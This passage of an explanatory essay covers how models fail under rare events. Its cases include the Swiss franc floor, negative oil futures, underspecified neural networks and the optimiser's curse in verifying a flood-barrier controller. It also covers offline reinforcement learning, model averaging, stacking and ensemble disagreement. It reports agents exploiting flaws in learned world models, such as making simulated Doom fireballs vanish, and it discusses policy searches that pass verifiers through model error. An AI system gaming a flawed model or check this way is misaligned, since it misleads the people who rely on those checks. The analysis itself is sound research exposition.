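Traders described the jump as a move of up to 300 standard deviations. The bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, replied that the end of the floor had been "absolutely certain" (Risk.net, *SNB's Danthine*). Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement Day*, describe the end of the floor as a complete surprise to market participants. Both can be true, since traders could have known that the floor would end someday without knowing when.

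Losses left customers of the American broker FXCM owing it $225 million that it counted as bad debts, and Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and Barclays reportedly lost $400 million between them, according to Business Insider. Leading Swiss shares lost $100 billion in value that day, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling*.

### A price below zero

An assumption can also exclude an event completely. A futures contract for American crude oil fell from $17.73 a barrel to −$37.63 on 20 April 2020, the day before it expired, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2020). The price had never been negative in the 37 years since such contracts began trading.

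Analysts often describe prices with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. Only positive numbers have logarithms, so this model gives negative prices zero probability, whatever data the analyst fits it to. Climate scientists could revise the bound that the 2021 heatwave broke because they had estimated it, but the lower bound of zero on prices is part of the log-normal model's form.

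The assumption makes sense for things that their owner can throw away, but anyone holding this contract when it expires must take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020) attributes the negative price to a shortage of storage space and of active buyers and sellers. Under those conditions, holders would pay someone else to take the oil. Price data from years with enough storage could not have revealed this, but anyone could have read the delivery terms.

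### Models that differ only in their random seed

A modeller can have the right equations and still lack the data to choose between very different predictions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, begin with a standard model of an epidemic in a population of N people, of whom S are susceptible and I are infected:

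dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Here β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. If people are infectious for one day, β is 1.1 and the epidemic peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once. If they are infectious for 30 days, β is about 0.13 and the peak is about 40%. The two curves are nearly identical in the first weeks. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model, the predicted peak depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by getting D from studies of patients.

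"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The paper reports a test of 50 copies of a neural network image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the order of the training data. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

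They found the same pattern in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth type. Choosing between them by test score would have left performance on the new camera more or less to chance.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates how much more evidence is needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another when results vary between random seeds. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses doctors' knowledge to constrain a prostate cancer model where the data don't determine its predictions.

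### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a list of turns between two of 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal.

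Such a score can be almost meaningless. The paper gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A harder test replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met roadworks. The table gives the share of routes that still reached the destination legally.

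| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A taxi that always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so the first two networks had no data on recovering from one. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the networks in the second and third rows both had 1.5 billion parameters. However, the random-walk network also had about three times as many training routes.

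Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes each network produced. Even for the random-walk network, it contained streets running in impossible directions, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map. (A later experiment of the same kind used planetary orbits.)

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network did contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could do so for only 12.7% of intersections. When they altered the random-walk network's activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the turn that was right from the new position.

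The random-walk network failed mainly because it lost track of where it was. This happened most on rides with at least 60 turns made and at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange map. Strengthening the network's internal signal for its true position raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The faulty routes were therefore poor evidence about the map, as the nearly perfect next turns had been.

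Researchers now use the taxi routes to compare training methods, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). Beckmann and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered most. In their hardest detour test, training on random walks raised the success rate from 0.2% to 63.1% for networks of the same size. Training a smaller network to also predict its next internal state raised the rate only from 77.5% to 78.5%. They suggest adding more of the long, distant rides to the training data. This is easy for Manhattan, because anyone can generate legal routes of any kind from a street map, but it requires already having the correct map.

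## How optimising against a model leads to its errors

To choose their new controller, the barrier engineers compared many policies, meaning rules for deciding when to close the gates, and kept the one that did best in the world model. A policy can do well there because it is good or because the model errs in its favour. Choosing the best of many makes such an error more likely, so the model is probably more wrong about the chosen policy than about a random one, and probably makes it look safer than it is.

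### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the engineers compare a thousand policies, all with a true flood probability of 10⁻³ per cycle. The errors in the model's estimates are random and, on a logarithmic scale, follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of 32 of the truth.

The lowest of a thousand draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the centre, so the lowest estimate should be near 10^(−3 − 3.24 × 1.5), or about 10⁻⁸. That is about one-seventieth of the specified limit of 10⁻⁶, though the chosen policy is exactly as dangerous as the others. A policy picked at random would have an estimate below the limit only 2.3% of the time. With ten policies, the lowest estimate would be near 5 × 10⁻⁶, and with a million, near 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

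Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the short proof. Let v be an option's true value and v̂ its estimate, and let c be the chosen option and b the one that is really best. Then

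v̂_c − v_c ≥ v̂_c − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten.

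Errors that all the estimates share do not have this effect. If the model underestimates every surge, it may underestimate the risk of every policy by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Model A's error about floods could be a shared error like this. The optimiser's curse adds to that error through other errors that differ between policies.

Those errors are usually largest where data are scarce. Suppose 990 of the policies close the gates early, as the human operators did, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The other ten close the gates late, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. A policy chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of these ten, but the policy with the lowest estimate has about a 95% chance.

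Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. If the engineers believe that true risks vary around 10⁻³ with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 3 × 10⁻⁴. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it becomes 3 × 10⁻⁶. Ben-Haim asks where such probabilities would come from, which matters here because the choice of standard deviation changes the result a hundredfold.

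### Extrapolation error in learning from fixed data

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, or agent, learns which actions earn the most reward. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, so the agent cannot try anything out. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, by adjusting it towards the target

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

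Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every possible action a′, including actions that nobody took in that state. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum can select an action whose value Q overestimates. The error then enters the target for the preceding state and spreads to earlier states.

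Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged robot at the same time, using the same algorithm and the same million time steps of data. Only the first agent chose the actions that produced the data, and it did much better in every trial. When it overestimated the value of an action, it could try the action and discover the mistake.

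The agent trained on the expert's data did badly too. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Fujimoto and colleagues responded with an algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to those in the data. Most later methods keep the policy near the data, restrict which actions are used to compute the target, or lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions, according to *SMAC* (2026).

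Searching for actions with high estimated value can lead far from the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 in size, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible action, while the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the limit of the permitted range.

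### Model exploitation

An agent can also practise inside a learned world model. If it finds a policy that succeeds there only because the model is wrong, researchers call this model exploitation. *World Models* (2018) gives an early example from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The model learned from 10,000 rounds of random play to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die. The agent then practised only inside the model. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

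A setting called the temperature controls how random the simulated game is. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures the practice was useless. At 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the model was wrong about every policy and the search did not cause the failure. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but too much made it hard for the agent to learn anything. Only scores in the real game showed which temperature was best, and the barrier engineers have no safe way to get equivalent scores.

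A nearly accurate model can still be exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that if a model does not rate all policies as equally good, and its ranking of them differs from the true one, then it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. This holds for any set of policies that includes all the small variations on some policy, even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies.

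The theorem does not say that an optimiser will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be large. A second result limits its size. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions for one step and the truth, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot disagree about a pair by more than ε each if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ),

where the left-hand side is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. If δ is 10⁻⁴, planning ten steps ahead allows reversals of about 0.01, and planning a hundred ahead allows reversals of about 1. But δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data, so a good fit to the record does not show that δ is small.

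### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

One remedy is to keep the simulated runs, or rollouts, short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each rollout from a state the agent had visited in the real environment and stopped it after a few steps, before errors could build up. They also used an ensemble, a group of models fitted to resampled versions of the data, and drew each prediction from a randomly chosen member. Their agent learned much faster than earlier ones and avoided model exploitation. But it also kept collecting real data, which would have corrected some of its mistakes.

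More recent evidence also suggests that exploitation is avoidable in some tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans after every step. In a task of swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum, its predicted rewards were close to its actual rewards.

Another remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each predicted reward, usually in proportion to how much an ensemble's predictions differ. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays that machine, even if the other one always pays. Without a penalty, it tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. A brief trial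 is sensible with slot machines, but on a flood barrier it could cause a disaster.

Ni and colleagues then tested an agent without penalties on 33 datasets, mostly of simulated robots. It used an ensemble of 100 models and continued each rollout until the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the data. On 12 datasets of walking and running, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. Adding a mild penalty barely changed the average, while the strongest penalty reduced it to 57.4. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to five lowered the average from 80.1 to 65.9.

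Shorter rollouts lowered the score even more. It fell to 22.5 when the agent stopped them at a level of disagreement that 10% of the data exceeded. When a rollout stops early, the agent has to use Q to estimate the remaining reward, and without a penalty or fresh data, nothing corrects Q's extrapolation error. Short rollouts therefore protect against errors in the world model but make the agent rely more on Q, which may also be wrong.

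Pessimism seems most useful when the data cover a narrow range of behaviour, as the barrier's record does. On 15 datasets of medium quality and narrow coverage, the agent without penalties was among the best methods on only three. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by testing the resulting policies in the true environment.

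*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) describes agents that use a model only where an ensemble's uncertainty is low. After 11 minutes of real-world data, one such agent raced a small one-wheeled robot substantially better than a conventional controller. Another system used the approach to block unsafe actions during learning, and had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit expected failures. But it offers no rigorous guarantee, and ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer.

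Engineers can also try to repair the model by asking people which of two simulated rollouts is more physically realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes this method and concentrates the questions where the model is most uncertain. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 simulated answers raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. The method is meant for obvious errors, such as an agent walking through a wall, but a person might see nothing wrong with a simulated gate that closes smoothly against a strong current.

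### What a proof certifies after a search

A sound proof establishes only how a policy behaves in the model, so it does not protect against the optimiser's curse. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system is produced, so developers may search for a policy that passes the verifier. Of the thousand policies with a true risk of 10⁻³, about 23 would pass, each with a correct proof.

Suppose one of the thousand policies is safe and certain to pass. Engineers who draw a single policy at random, and give up if it fails, have a 2.3% chance of installing a dangerous one. If they keep drawing until a policy passes, their chance of installing a dangerous one is about 96%. A pass is equally weak evidence in both cases, but repeated drawing guarantees that they will get one. A more directed search could be worse than random draws, since it can move towards the policies that the model misjudges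 most. If AI agents make proofs much easier to produce, developers will also be able to try many more candidates against the same model.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor. It finds a promising shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified.

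Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for model error by assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A policy proved safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that is 99%. But the bound has to hold for the steps the chosen policy will take. An estimate of ε from early gate closures does not apply to a policy that closes the gates late.

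### The cost of limiting the search

Restricting the policy to well-sampled conditions removes much of the problem. If all thousand policies close the gates early, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the lowest estimate will be about 10⁻⁴, and the verifier will correctly reject every policy. Shipping loses the benefit of late closures, and the engineers still face tail events, which 10,000 cycles are too few to rule out.

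Alternatively, the verifier could require a policy to pass in several models. If the models' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a policy with a true risk of 10⁻³ has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing in two models and a 1 in 85,000 chance of passing in three. With three models, the chance that any of the thousand dangerous policies passes is about 1%. But models fitted to the same record often share errors. If none of them allows for a jammed gate, adding more models with the same omission will not expose the danger.

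Requiring a policy to pass in more models also rejects more good policies. A policy with a true risk of 10⁻⁸ would pass in a single model 91% of the time, but in all of ten independent models only 38% of the time. A related method, safe policy improvement, accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one in every model consistent with the data. Delgrange notes that this takes a lot of data and does not scale to general problems.

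The engineers could also keep one model out of the search and use it only for the final check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the value of such a check depends on whether the evaluator is independent and whether its simulations cover the relevant conditions. The engineers can use the reserved model this way only once, because if the chosen policy fails and they keep searching until another passes, they are selecting for the reserved model's errors as well.

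## Averaging and ensembles when every candidate model is wrong

The barrier engineers could combine several models into a single forecast and verify the policy against that, instead of requiring the policy to pass in each model. Statisticians have several methods for combining forecasts. How well these methods work depends on whether the true process is among the candidate models.

### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

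Bernardo and Smith, in their textbook *Bayesian Theory*, distinguish three settings. In the M-closed setting, one of the candidate models is true, though nobody knows which. In the M-complete setting, the analysts have a true model in mind but use simpler candidates because the true one is too hard to compute with or explain. In the M-open setting, the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down.

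The barrier example is M-closed if the engineers list both A and B. It would be M-complete if they trusted a detailed simulation of the river but had only enough computing power to run simpler approximations of it. With a real river they are more likely to be in the M-open setting, where they know that every model they have leaves something out but don't know what. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can even conceive of a true model.

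### Model averaging and its collapse

Bayesian model averaging combines K models' forecasts of a new observation ỹ in proportion to the models' posterior probabilities:

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ p(Mₖ | y) p(ỹ | y, Mₖ), where p(Mₖ | y) ∝ p(Mₖ) p(y | Mₖ).

The last factor, the marginal likelihood, is the probability that model Mₖ gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior for its parameters. If the true model is on the list and the priors are right, no other combination forecasts better on average.

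Even if every model on the list is wrong, the posterior weight moves to one of them as data accumulate. Suppose one model fits better than another by an average of 0.01 nats per observation. After 1,000 observations it leads by 10 nats, which turns even prior odds into odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. After 2,000 observations the odds are nearly 500 million to 1. Even odds this high mean only that the favoured model is less wrong about the recorded data, not that it is likely to be true.

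In a simple example from *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017), the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidates are bell curves of the same width, centred on each whole number from 1 to 8. The curve centred on 3 fits better than the one centred on 4 by an average of 0.1 nats per observation, so after 200 observations model averaging usually puts almost all its weight on the curve centred on 3.

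The weights can also change for reasons unrelated to how well the models forecast. Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the curve centred on 4, each with the same prior probability as the other models. With only 15 observations, the copies took weight from the better model and the forecast got worse. The weights also depend on the prior for each model's parameters. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and the analyst widens its prior from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 100. The estimate hardly changes, but the model's marginal likelihood falls about tenfold because the wider prior puts more probability on values the data rule out.

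### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best held-out score. With the log score, the weights maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ),

where no weight is negative and they sum to 1. The weights are not probabilities that the models are true. Two wrong models can both keep substantial weight, however much data there is, if a mixture of them forecasts better than either one alone.

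In the bell-curve example, stacking scored better than model averaging except with extremely small samples, and adding duplicate models left its forecast essentially unchanged. Stacking could not recover the true curve, because no mixture of the eight candidates equals a bell curve centred on 3.4.

Yao and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended on 15 variables and gave each of 15 candidate models only one of them. With 5 to 200 observations, stacking seemed to outperform the six alternatives they tried. Model averaging did better than picking one model when there were few observations, but lost that advantage as its weight concentrated on a single model. In an M-closed version, the first candidate used one variable, the second used two, and so on, so the fifteenth was the true model. With plenty of data, nearly every method put its weight on that model. Model averaging was an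 exception because of the priors on the models' parameters.

Stacking needs enough data for the held-out scores to be reliable. Yao and colleagues found these scores poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. Le and Clarke proved that in M-complete problems the stacking weights minimise the expected loss in the limit as data accumulate. The proof does not extend to M-open problems, because as Le and Clarke define them, these have no true distribution over which to take the expectation.

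Ordinary stacking uses the same weights in all conditions, although one model may be better in calm weather and another in storms. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) lets the weights vary with the conditions. Estimating separate weights for every condition would make them very noisy, so the method pulls them towards each other. For conditions with no data, that pull determines the weights almost entirely.

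### Predictively oriented posteriors

The same collapse happens inside a single model. As data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior narrows around the parameter value that fits best overall, even if no value fits well. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose an alternative. Let Q be a distribution over the parameter θ, and let KL(Q‖π) measure how far Q is from the prior π. The two methods choose the Q that minimises:

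- **Bayesian posterior:** −Σᵢ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖π)
- **Predictively oriented posterior:** −Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖π)

The two formulas differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The first scores each parameter value and then averages the scores, so with enough data it favours putting all the weight on the best value. The second scores the averaged forecast, as stacking does.

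Suppose half of all surges centre on 1 metre and half on 3 metres, but the model allows only one centre, with a fixed and fairly narrow spread. The Bayesian posterior will narrow around 2 metres, where few surges occur. The predictively oriented posterior will put about half its weight near 1 metre and half near 3. If the model is correct, both posteriors narrow around the true value.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the two posteriors as a test. When applied to maps of underground rock made from the travel times of seismic waves, the test detected when the model had the wrong sensor locations. The new posteriors are harder to compute than ordinary ones, so *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) gives an approximation that standard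 algorithms can sample from.

McLatchie and colleagues describe the weight on each parameter value as proportional to the fraction of the data that the value describes best. A parameter value that matters only for floods does not best describe any part of a flood-free record. Liu and colleagues' test would not expose model A either, because A describes flood-free cycles correctly.

### The barrier with and without model B

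Suppose the engineers list A and B and give them equal prior probabilities. After 10,000 cycles without a flood, B's posterior probability is about 47.5%. The averaged flood probability per cycle is

0.475 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.525 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.75 × 10⁻⁶.

This is nearly five times the limit, so the verifier rightly rejects the controller. The engineers got this result because they had thought of B and given it a high enough prior probability. If that prior had been below about 11%, the average would have been under the limit and the controller would have passed.

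If B is not on the list, the average may not reveal the danger whatever the weights, because it always lies between the lowest and highest flood probabilities of the listed models. If those probabilities are all below 10⁻⁶, so is the average. It is more cautious to use the most alarming plausible model, as in a harm bound proposed by Bengio and colleagues, but this also requires an alarming model on the list.

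Stacking does worse than model averaging here, even when B is among the candidates. A scores slightly better than B in every flood-free cycle, so stacking gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, and the combined flood probability is 10⁻⁹. A's total lead is only 0.1 nats, but stacking uses the best-scoring weights however small the lead. A single flood in the record would change the weights to 0 for A and 1 for B.

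Model averaging kept B because A and B make the same predictions about ordinary water levels. Real models seldom match so closely. Suppose B described ordinary levels slightly worse than A, by 0.01 nats per cycle. Over 10,000 cycles A would lead by 100 nats, and B's posterior probability would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. It would take eleven floods, each worth 9.2 nats to B, to erase that lead. The averaged flood probability would be 10⁻⁹ again, and the engineers would have discarded B's correct flood probability because of a small error about ordinary tides.

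Stacking might keep some weight on this version of B if B predicted some ordinary cycles better than A did. But the weight would depend on how many such cycles there were and how much better B predicted them, and neither is necessarily related to floods.

### 250 programs from a language model

A longer list is more likely to include something like B, and language models can now write the candidates. In Large Language Bayes, a user describes a problem in words, a language model writes many probabilistic programs for it, and model averaging combines the results. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* that there is no reason to expect the true process to be among these programs. They replace the averaging with stacking.

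Bhide and colleagues tested this on three tasks, predicting the expected annual losses of American counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfire. For each task, the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs from the description alone. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that did not run, then fitted the rest to losses from 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others.

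| Task | Largest weight, model averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Held-out log score, model averaging | Held-out log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Model averaging put almost all its weight on one program after only 20 observations. Stacking spread the weight more widely, but only over the equivalent of 1.6 to 1.9 equally weighted programs. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that model averaging had weighted most heavily, yet the two methods' scores were nearly identical. With ten test counties, differences this small are weak evidence of which weights are better.

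The score for inland flooding is very poor under both methods, and dividing the weight between two programs did not help. Even if the −370 is a total spread evenly over the ten counties, the combined forecast gave each actual loss a density of about e⁻³⁷, or 10⁻¹⁶. The losses were heavy-tailed, so the most likely explanation is that at least one test county had a loss far outside what the favoured programs allowed for.

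Bhide and colleagues also added a penalty that discourages the stacking weights from moving far from the model-averaging weights:

λ KL(w_averaging ‖ w_stacking).

In the barrier example, a penalty with λ = 1 would leave B with a weight of about 45% after a flood-free record, which is enough to reject the controller. B would keep that much weight because the engineers' prior gave it a probability of one half. Bhide and colleagues chose λ by its score on validation data, but flood-free validation data would favour the smallest λ available, and so the least weight on B.

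The paper acknowledges that its results do not show that the weights capture the true uncertainty, and that the mixture depends on the quality and diversity of the programs. Since one language model wrote all 250 programs, a possibility it tends to omit could be missing from every one.

### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can be useful even if its average is wrong, because its members' predictions may diverge under unfamiliar conditions. The usual machine-learning version is a deep ensemble, made of copies of one neural network trained from different random starting values. Training makes the copies' predictions similar where there are data, but they may differ elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their image classifiers.

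Disagreement between models often works as a warning. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks that outline brain tumours in scans. On corrupted images, their disagreement rose while the confidence of a single network did not. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement between models predicted relative accuracy well on unfamiliar data, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 on two sets of images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that predict how an environment responds to actions, but treats disagreement as only a proxy for uncertainty. Methods that use a single network need less computation but are not clearly better. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) compared several of these methods on simulations of atoms, and none consistently beat an ensemble.

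Disagreement fails as a warning when the members make the same error. Suppose each member's error has mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ. With M members,

average variance between members = (1 − ρ)s²

variance of the averaged prediction's error = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M.

Suppose each of ten models in an ensemble has a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.9. Their predictions typically spread about 0.32s around their average, but the average itself is typically wrong by about 0.95s, three times as much. A thousand such models would do barely better, because averaging cannot remove an error they share.

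*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found shared errors in an ensemble of ten networks trained to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine had average errors of about 2.5%, and the tenth, which had trained badly, had an average error of 6.7%. The ensemble's 95% bands should have contained the correct value 95% of the time, but over five test simulations they did so 42% of the time. The figure fell to 5% in the worst simulation, where the networks agreed closely but were wrong in the same way.

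### Spread that shrinks far from the data

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, examined how disagreement among networks changes as they are applied further from their training data. The networks predicted the energy of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four 100-member ensembles, one each by resampling the data, randomly switching off parts of a network, varying the starting values, and saving copies of one network during training.

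On held-out data similar to the training data, the spread between members was roughly the size of the errors, though the resampled ensemble's spread was often too small. Kurniawan and colleagues then compressed and stretched simulated crystals by 10%, or by 20% for graphite and graphene, and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations. At first the spread increased, but more slowly than the error. Further out it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four ensembles behaved this way, and a more modern type of network had similar problems. When diamond was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off although the real energy rises, and the spread between members was small.

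One suggested cause is that the networks' internal signals reach their maximum or minimum values far from the data, so the outputs stop varying. But Kurniawan and colleagues found the same saturation near ordinary atomic spacings, where the predictions were good, so saturation cannot be the whole explanation. They conclude that spread can indicate extrapolation but does not reliably show how far the model is extrapolating. Kahle and Zipoli also found that such ensembles are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, and recommended calibrating each ensemble for its system (*On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, 2021).

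An alarm based on disagreement could therefore go off for a gate closure slightly later than any on record but not for a much later one, when a jam may be more likely. The engineers could calibrate the alarm only with data from late closures, which they don't have.

Some ways of building an ensemble also guarantee that its members will agree. Resampling a flood-free record a thousand times produces a thousand records without a flood. Similarly, some normalising flows cannot turn Gaussian noise into a heavy-tailed distribution, so a hundred of them trained as an ensemble will all have thin tails, differing only in how thin.

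Agreement between ensembles can become less informative as the ensembles get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that if analysts build several ensembles in the same way, the disagreement between them shrinks towards zero as each one grows, because their averages converge on the same value, whether or not that value is right.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists routinely combine models from research groups around the world, but these models are not fully independent. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out that the groups share scientific literature, approximations, evaluation data and even sections of code. They describe a study by Boé in which sharing even one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two models' results measurably more similar.

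Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the main international comparisons. The published version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), sorts them into 12 main families and reports that models in the same family often have similar climate properties. Kuma and colleagues also cite Pennell and Reichler's estimate that 24 models contained about as much information as eight independent ones.

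Even weak correlations can have an effect this large. If M models' errors have equal variances and correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 24 models to be worth eight, ρ need only be about 0.09. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 12.

Abramowitz and colleagues note that good models should resemble each other where the evidence is strong, and that using the same equations of fluid motion need not count as harmful dependence. Independence matters more for processes that observations constrain poorly, such as the behaviour of clouds too small to simulate directly. Because some similarity is desirable, dependence is hard to correct for. Analysts can give less weight to models with many close relatives, but Kuma and colleagues observe that modellers may have copied a model because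 it was good.

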